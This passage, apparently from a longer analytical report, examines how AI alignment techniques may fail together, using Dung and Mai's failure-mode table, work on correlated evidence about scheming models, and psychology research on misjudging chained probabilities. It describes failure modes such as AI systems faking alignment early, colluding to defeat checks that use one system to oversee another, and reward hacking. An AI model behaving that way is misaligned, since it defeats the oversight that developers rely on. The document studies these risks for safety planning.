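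According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the model has become the de facto standard since the international safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The standard's checklist of 37 questions gives a β of 0.5–5% for logic units and 1–10% for sensors and the devices they operate. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. In the portfolio above, the common cause accounts for 0.5 of each agenda's 0.8 chance of failure, so β is 63%, far above both ranges. The 0.5 is invented, but it illustrates how much larger the share of failures from a common cause could be for a portfolio of agendas than for duplicate sensors.

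The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. That fits the case where the industry rejects all safety methods, but a sudden jump in AI capability might make some agendas fail and leave others intact. Engineers have more detailed models for such cases, but these models need more data.

Separate teams do not necessarily make independent errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many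 of these failures came from parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous for everyone.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been below one per million. Alignment agendas start from different central ideas, so they may be more diverse than programs written to one specification, but they too could all fail on the hardest parts of the problem.

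### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

AI developers increasingly describe their safety plans as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, current techniques for managing AI risk are all flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines this question for seven alignment techniques.

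They first compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The single technique leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. If disaster requires all ten techniques to fail, and they fail independently, its probability is 0.1¹⁰, or 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection.

The beta-factor model covers the cases between these extremes. If 5% of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten (β = 5%), the chance of disaster is about 0.005. That is half the chance with the single reliable technique, but 50 million times the chance if the ten techniques failed independently. The ten techniques are better than the single one only if β is below about 10%.

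Dung and Mai chose techniques from four influential families:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards what they prefer.
- **RLAIF** (reinforcement learning from AI feedback): an AI system rates the outputs instead, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
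- **Debate**: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it to change behaviour.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** (the iterated distillation and amplification mentioned earlier): a person divides a task among weaker AI systems, and training turns the combined result into a stronger system.

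They then judged whether each technique has each of seven failure modes. A failure mode here is a condition under which there is a non-negligible chance that the technique doesn't provide safety. The conditions are:

- **Alignment tax**: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- **Capability jump**: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception**: models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
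- **Collusion**: AI systems work together to defeat techniques that use some systems to check others.
- **Emergent misalignment**: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation**: judging how well a task was done is not much easier than doing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation**: models learn to behave well in training but behave dangerously in new situations.

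The table gives their judgements, where "yes" means that the technique has the failure mode. The totals count only definite cases.

| | Alignment tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
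| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | 2 |

A short argument supports each entry. RLHF has the capability failure mode because people cannot rate statements whose truth they cannot assess. It avoids collusion because only people provide the feedback. Debate should work better for superhuman systems, but Dung and Mai compare a human judge of superintelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between humans. Representation engineering could teach a model to deceive more skilfully instead of making it honest. Scientist AI would probably perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers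 would have strong reasons not to use it.

Dung and Mai conclude that the three cheapest training techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their failure modes, because all three rely on today's standard way of building models. Relying on these three alone would therefore be very risky. Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising in theory, but doubt that private companies would pay for them, so they suggest publicly funded projects. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that both definitely have.

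In the alignment tax column, low willingness to pay is a failure mode for two techniques, unclear for one, and not a failure mode for the other four. Adoption is therefore a step that all the agendas share but are not equally likely to pass. Leaving it out would unfairly favour Scientist AI in a comparison with RLHF, whereas between RLHF and RLAIF it comes much closer to cancelling out. Low willingness to pay would not limit the whole set, because developers could still adopt the techniques with a low tax, but those are the techniques most likely to fail together.

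Dangerous generalisation is closer to a common cause, since it affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai call it one of the most pressing research areas, and the portfolio calculation supports this view. A better understanding of how models generalise could raise the chances of success for six techniques at once, though it might not change their ranking.

### How far to trust the table

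The published table and text are inconsistent about iterated amplification. The table doesn't list early deception or collusion as failure modes for it, but according to the text, AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The discussion later lists debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques without a potential early deception problem, which also contradicts the table. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability jumps as unclear, but the text counts them as a failure mode because even a system without goals might manipulate people or help someone to misuse it. Scientist AI would then have two failure modes.

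These discrepancies matter because Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising "because they have the lowest number of failure modes". In the table, representation engineering and iterated amplification each have two. When the table is corrected to match the text, representation engineering ties with Scientist AI for the fewest definite failure modes, and iterated amplification has considerably more than either. In the discussion, Dung and Mai also describe representation engineering as free of dangerous generalisation, although they list it as a failure mode in both the table and the detailed analysis.

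Even a correct count of failure modes would be weak evidence, just as the number of links in a chain is. "Extreme or discontinuous" capability is one column but could easily be two, and one likely failure mode can matter more than several unlikely ones. The table gives Scientist AI only one definite failure mode, the alignment tax, but Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to accept that tax, so they expect this failure condition to hold.

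Two techniques that can fail under the same condition won't necessarily both fail whenever it holds. Suppose the condition holds with probability 0.3, and each technique then fails with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Each technique fails 6% of the time overall. Both fail 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.36% if they were fully independent and 6% if they always failed together. The table shows that two techniques share a condition, but estimating their correlation also requires the probability of the condition and the probability that each technique fails under it.

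Conversely, two techniques without a common failure mode can still fail at the same time. Scientist AI and representation engineering have no definite failure mode in common, and this holds however the unclear entries for Scientist AI are settled. On this measure they complement each other better than debate and representation engineering do. But if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and models become deceptive early, both techniques fail. Such combinations are especially likely if the conditions have a common cause. For example, a race between companies could reduce willingness to pay for safety and bring sudden jumps in capability.

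Some of the entries also depend on one another. Debate has a "no" for early deception because honest strategies can win in formal models of debate. But collusion is one of debate's failure modes, and the result offers little reassurance if both debaters are deceptive and collude. The "no" therefore holds only while the debaters actually compete.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain, and they measured none of the entries. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently. None of the seven techniques comes from agent foundations, so the table can't be used to rank that agenda against applied work. The table's best-supported result is the overlap among the three standard training techniques, because it follows from something the techniques visibly share. The ranking of proposals that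 nobody has built at full scale is much less certain.

The paper has drawn little direct criticism. An Effective Altruism Forum post by Foom, a science journalism site that interviewed Dung, received no comments. Dung said there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth requires in AI, and was surprised that it fell to two academics to supply some. According to the paper, no earlier work had been dedicated to the question, though others had raised it more briefly. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argued for stacking many techniques and said that perhaps the weakest assumption was that they fail independently, since a powerful misaligned system might break all of them at once. It predicted that correlation would stay below that extreme because the system would not know exactly which defences were in place. Developers can keep this advantage only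 if they keep some defences secret, including from the models they train on published research.

### Correlation in the research itself

The evidence that a technique works can also be correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. Its example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

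Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, and that there is a 30% chance their common theory is wrong, whether or not the model is scheming. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming remains 20%. The overall chance of scheming therefore cannot fall below 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, however many papers rely on the theory. A single paper that doesn't rely on it could be more useful than ten more that do.

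Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model share training and parameters. Reviewers' biases and the papers' similar methods add to the correlation. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes wrong at the same time. The portfolio calculation above assumed that people would recognise whichever agenda had worked, and correlated errors undermine that assumption for all the agendas at once.

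Some measurements support this, though none covers whole agendas. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities increase, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. This is a problem for RLAIF, and for any debate in which a model replaces the human judge, even if the systems never collude.

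In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for training methods to correct known alignment failures. In most of the ten runs, the agents settled on a single type of method part-way through, but in the runs on privacy, faithfulness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), they kept exploring to the end. The agents may have settled on one type of method because it worked, so this doesn't prove that their results will fail together. But if researchers in every agenda rely on the same few models, the agendas share a factor that can make them fail together, and comparing their central ideas would not reveal it.

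## Experiments on how people judge chains of events

The calculations above took each link's probability as given. In practice someone has to estimate it, usually from a description that an agenda's supporters or critics wrote. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how people judge events that have several parts. People often rate a chain as more likely than its links allow. But their estimates fall when someone lists the ways a thing can fail, and rise when the list leaves some out. The subjects in these studies judged marbles, tennis matches, diplomatic crises and cars that wouldn't start, not alignment agendas, so applying the results to agendas takes some extrapolation.

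### Bets on several events in a row

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (probability 0.50)
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting it back each time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48)
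- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52)

A significant majority preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the single draw, and most people also preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one red. Both times they chose the worse bet. Its chance of winning was only two percentage points lower, so the experiment is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

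Tversky and Kahneman explain both choices by anchoring, in which people start from the number in front of them, here 0.9 or 0.1, and adjust it too little. The same thing happened when high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order.

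Tversky and Kahneman expected this bias to make planners too optimistic, since a new product succeeds only if every stage of its development does. They also expected people to underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system that breaks if any one part fails. An impact chain fits both descriptions. The chance that every link holds and the chance that at least one breaks add up to 1, so overestimating the first is the same mistake as underestimating the second.

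Later researchers asked people for probabilities instead of bets. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) had people estimate the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their answer at or below the probability of the least likely event, and the group greatly overestimated overall. In *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose that most people start from the less likely of two events and move up or down from it almost at random, while the other event plays no obvious role. Nobody knows whether this habit extends to longer chains. If it does, people would give a chain with one link at 0.5 and five at 0.8 about an even chance, when its true chance is 0.16.

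### Stories with more detail

The best-known error of this kind is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each statement matched the description. When they removed the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the error.

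An obvious objection is that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no error. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions that made this reading less natural:

| Version of the Linda question | Subjects | Rated or chose "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
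| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |

The drop from 82% to 57% suggests that misreading explains some of the errors, but most of the undergraduates still made the error with the clearer wording. Practising physicians did no better on a similar question. On average, 91% ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who later answered a question about how they had read the single-symptom option, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms too.

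Tversky and Kahneman ran a dice game without using the words "probability" or "and". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so the shorter sequence appeared whenever the longer one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die. Of the results in this research, this one is the hardest to reconcile with Gigerenzer's (1991) argument that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory.

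How often people commit the fallacy depends heavily on the events. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, cite rates from about 10% to 85%. The rate is highest when an unlikely event is paired with a likely one that makes it more probable. As evidence against Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, they cite an experiment in which the fallacy was just as common in questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, where no description could make one answer seem to fit better. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use several different strategies. The fallacy is well established, but its cause is disputed. Tversky and Kahneman built their questions to provoke it, so their rates can't show how common it is in ordinary judgement.

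People are more likely to judge two events together as more probable than one of them alone when the events are causally linked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with a different, unrelated man being over 55, the rate fell to 29%. They suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first, higher figure raises their estimate of the second. Impact chains consist almost entirely of causally linked steps. A reader who finds it very plausible that engineers could use a correct theory of agents may give too little weight to the chance that nobody finds one.

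The experiment closest to a comparison of agendas had 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although both events together must be less likely than the suspension alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, as a funder may see only one description of each agenda.

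These answers are inconsistent, but they do not show which group was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made the longer scenario seem too likely. It may also have suggested a route to a diplomatic break that the first group never considered, which would mean that the first group's estimate was too low.

### Missing branches and unpacked events

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In an experiment published in 1978 and described in their *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. One group saw six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, and asked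 how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief branches combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other". They put only about twice as much there as the first group did, so roughly four-fifths of the missing share went to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

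Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too failed to adjust fully. So knowledge probably helps somewhat, but an expert reviewer can't be relied on to notice everything an agenda's description leaves out.

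The original paper, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), also reports that presenting one branch as two made people think it more important. Adding detail to the whole tree, or within some branches, had only small effects. So people may give an obstacle more weight when an analyst splits it into two links, but probably not much more when the analyst keeps it as one link and describes it in more detail.

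*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of such effects. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

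"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of its components. If A₁ and A₂ are the only two ways A can happen, s(A) is typically less than s(A₁) + s(A₂). Unpacking an event should therefore raise its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative should lower it. The experiments confirmed both predictions. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

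Suppose a reviewer gives "the agenda succeeds" a support of 6 and "the agenda fails" a support of 4. The judged chance of success is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. A colleague then divides failure into "the research fails" and "the research succeeds but nobody adopts it", and the reviewer gives each a support of 3. The judged chance of success falls to 6 / (6 + 3 + 3) = 0.5, although nothing about the agenda has changed.

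An agenda fails if its first link breaks, or if the first holds and the second breaks, and so on. Writing out a chain link by link therefore unpacks failure into the separate ways it can happen, which should make success seem less likely. Writing out several routes to success has the opposite effect. A reader who learns that a theorem could help either by yielding a training procedure or by helping engineers avoid a dangerous design will probably rate the theory agenda higher than one who reads only that the theorem "could help". Some of that increase may be justified if the reader had not thought of the second route.

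### When splitting a question helps

Asking for the parts before the whole makes people more consistent. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 experiments, 147 students without training in statistics estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Most of the students (65%) gave a higher figure for the second. In a new group of 159 who first estimated the percentage of men over 55, only 31% made this error. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage" reduced the rate to 25%, and the two changes together reduced it to 11%.

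Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who estimates that 2% of the men have had a heart attack, and that 1% are over 55 and have had one, obeys the conjunction rule, but both estimates may be far from the true figures. These tests did not compare the students' estimates with the survey's actual results.

Conditional questions, which an impact chain needs, have a consistency problem of their own. For any two possible events,

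P(A given B) / P(B given A) = P(A) / P(B)

so if A is more likely than B, A given B must be more likely than B given A. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people's judgements of political events can break this rule. Two analysts who split the same outcome differently may therefore disagree about its probability even if both multiply correctly, and a single analyst may disagree with their own direct estimate.

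Costello and Watts have a model that helps to explain when splitting improves accuracy. They suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of cases and counting those in which the event happened, but misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate of an event with true probability P is then

(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5. The simplest form of the model cannot produce fallacy rates above 50%, and Costello and Watts extend it to explain the higher rates. The simple form is enough to show the effect of splitting, and the table applies it to two invented chains of five independent links, with d set at 0.1 and independent errors in each estimate.

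| | Every link at 0.9 | Every link at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the chain holds | 0.59 | 0.010 |
| Average direct estimate of the whole chain | 0.57 | 0.108 |
| Product of the average link estimates | 0.37 | 0.013 |

When the links are strong, the direct estimate is nearly right and multiplication gives a figure that is much too low. Multiplication is more useful for weak links, where it nearly corrects a direct estimate that is about ten times too high. Splitting therefore helps most when a chain is unlikely to hold, and hurts most when it has many near-certain steps. In the dialogue about 24 conditions, each condition needed a probability of about 0.996 for the true chance to be 0.9. If the conditions are independent, misreading just 2% of cases would reduce the product to about 0.56. This is one way to commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy without wanting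 to make the outcome look unlikely.

An analyst who doesn't know which kind of chain this is can estimate it both link by link and directly. If the two results differ widely, the next step is to check whether the link estimates are too cautious or the direct estimate ignores some of the links.

### Two agendas in unequal detail

Suppose a funder reads the theory agenda as the six numbered links set out earlier, and the training agenda as a short account of a method that made a model more honest and should work on its successor. The list separates the ways the theory agenda could fail. The causal story leaves out whether the tests measured honesty and whether developers will adopt the method and keep using it under competition. Based on the results above, the theory agenda should seem less likely to succeed than it would as a story, and the training agenda should seem more likely to succeed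 than it would as a full list of links. If the formats were swapped, the bias would favour the theory agenda.

No experiment shows how large this bias would be for agendas. Added detail had small effects in the fault-tree study, so the bias may not always be large, but reducing it takes little work. The funder can have both chains written out in the same form and ask someone who hasn't read either description to list the ways each agenda could fail. The funder can also ask for link estimates as counts, such as how many of 100 similar methods developers would adopt.

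Some distortion can remain even when both chains are estimated in equal detail. The earlier chain of nine links at 0.97 each is about 3.5 times as likely to hold as the chain of three links at 0.6 each. If the same funder estimates every link in both chains with d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.876 and 0.58, and the products are about 0.30 and 0.20. The longer chain is still judged more likely to hold, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

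## Forecasts made by multiplying stages

The best-known case of plausible stage estimates multiplying to a figure far too low comes from political forecasting. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight, published *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, on Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital recounts it, Trump had to survive the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, which put his chance of winning the nomination at no more than roughly 2% (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

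By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that Silver made a general mistake, and divides it into three errors.

The most important error in these forecasts is failing to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates, he pictured Trump as he was in August 2015, rather than a Trump who had already made it to March.

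Another error is to treat a stage as required when the outcome can be reached without it. Yudkowsky thought this mattered little in Silver's case, but Arbital points out that the sixth stage never took place, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a convention fight. If half the ways of passing the fifth stage made the sixth unnecessary, the chance of getting past both would have been 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375, with every other figure left at 50%.

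The remaining error is to keep every probability near the middle, which lets a forecaster make anything look improbable by listing enough stages. Yudkowsky reckoned that the market price implied roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Anyone who has read about overconfidence would hesitate to give such high figures without a market to support them.

Correcting the last two stages explains only part of the error. If the first four stay at 50% each and the last two have a combined probability of 74%, the forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Silver later wrote, in a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. A forecast of 12% would have required a probability of about 63% for each of the first four stages.

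### Why it is hard to condition on a surprise

Silver knew that later stages depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

An example shows how large the change should be. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought there was a 10% chance that Trump had deep support, in which case he would pass each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he was a fad and would pass each stage with probability 0.4. The initial chance of passing any two given stages is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.23. After four successes, the chance that his support is deep has risen from 10% to 74%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 0.64. The forecaster has to base most of his later estimates on a theory that he first thought unlikely. Watching Trump win would give him a reason to look for that theory, because he would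 need to explain the wins, but merely supposing that Trump gets through "somehow" would not.

The difficulty grows with the number of stages. Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death to revive them later) would work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the early steps, getting frozen and staying frozen, would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also reduce most of the later obstacles. The commenter doubted that anyone could search for such explanations at each of about 30 steps.

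### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his figures were conditional, as a footnote had stated. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also considered physical revival, as an alternative to simulating the brain on a computer, and put its probability below 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what result would make him sign up.

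Kaufman accepted two of the criticisms in part. He agreed that imagining earlier successes properly is very hard, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also corrected his first version, which had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. So even when a list of probabilities is labelled "conditional", readers still have to check whether the figures were changed to match.

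People also use this method in practice. Kaufman pointed to conversion funnels, in which a business multiplies the share of people who pass each step on the way to a purchase, and said that these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, reported that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time, but this is an anecdote without scores. Kaufman's example is more solid but less relevant to alignment, because a business can measure how many people pass each step, as drug companies can with clinical trials, while nobody has such rates for alignment agendas.

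The chain rule is a theorem, so an estimate can go wrong only through its inputs or through a stage that isn't required. Some commenters therefore objected to the word "fallacy", which blurs the difference between splitting a question into stages and making one of the errors Yudkowsky describes, and lets a critic dismiss any multi-stage estimate without finding a wrong number in it.

Silver's forecast is also weak evidence about the method. If fifty events are each correctly given a 2% chance, one should happen on average, and Yudkowsky picked this forecast after it had gone wrong. According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver made the same point about judging a single event, but thought most of the problem might have been that his early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed, and added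 that clear signs had long pointed towards Trump. On this account, Silver's main mistake was to set aside the data, and that would have spoiled a direct estimate too.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the last two stages still looks right, although comparing 25% with 74% does not prove it. Silver's figure was an average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, while the market also knew how he had passed them. But for 25% to be right on average, the other ways must have left him much worse off. If a quarter of all the ways led to a 74% chance, for example, the rest would have to average about 9%. It is hard to believe that a candidate who had survived the winnowing would usually be in such a poor position.

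### Too many routes

The opposite mistake is to make an outcome look too likely by listing many ways to reach it. Suppose a supporter of theoretical research lists eight independent ways in which a theorem could make AI safer and gives each a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If the true chance for each is 2%, that falls to about 15%. And if all eight depend on a correct theory that has only a 20% chance of existing, the chance that at least one works can't exceed 20%, however many are listed.

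People seldom write this calculation out. More often, they call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and give no number that readers can check.

The two mistakes use the same arithmetic, because failing at any stage on the way to one outcome leads to its opposite. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year. Even a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. A pessimist could use this list to make extinction look likely, just as an optimist could make a disaster look unlikely by listing everything that must happen first.

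### Five stages to disaster

Harms was answering a pseudonymous blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence. The review gave humanity five successive ways to escape:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to make them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed (70%).
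- A near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- AI proves unable to overpower humanity (20%).

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog still regarded this as an appalling risk.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy in the review, and replied that each probability already assumed that the earlier ways of avoiding disaster had failed. Bentham's Bulldog also argued that the estimate differed from Silver's forecast because Trump, having passed three stages, would very likely pass the rest, whereas disaster would be far from certain even if AI were misaligned.

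Harms replied that the reasoning did not match the stated condition. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet the review's grounds for optimism there included steering the AI's drives by reinforcement learning, which is part of ordinary training. Harms suggested merging the second and third stages into one with a 91% chance of success. That leaves the product unchanged, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but it exposes how confident the two figures of 70% are when taken together. Harms also listed routes to disaster that the stages leave out, such as a single rogue system among many aligned ones, or a gradual loss of human influence. (Bentham's Bulldog had treated deliberate misuse separately, at 8%.)

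The objection about double counting is the strongest because it identifies particular evidence that was used twice. If full conditioning lowered the probabilities of the third and fourth escapes to 40% each, the risk would triple to 7.8%, but Harms does not show that those figures are right. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defended the original result as close to the 5% median in a large survey of AI experts, but agreement on a total is weak evidence that the stages behind it are sound.

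Harms also split a stage himself, observing that the third escape needs researchers to find a method in time and developers to use it in every AI that matters, and that an alignment tax could prevent this. If the chance of adoption is 0.8, the review's 70% requires the research to succeed with a probability of nearly 0.88. This is a fair use of the technique Harms was criticising, since treating the escape as a single stage had hidden the need for adoption.

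### Transformative AI by 2043

A longer chain provoked a similar dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered a contest held by Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, physical work included, for $25 an hour or less. They multiplied ten factors, each conditional on the ones before it, and repeated the exercise for 2100:

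| Factor | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not applicable |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
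| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

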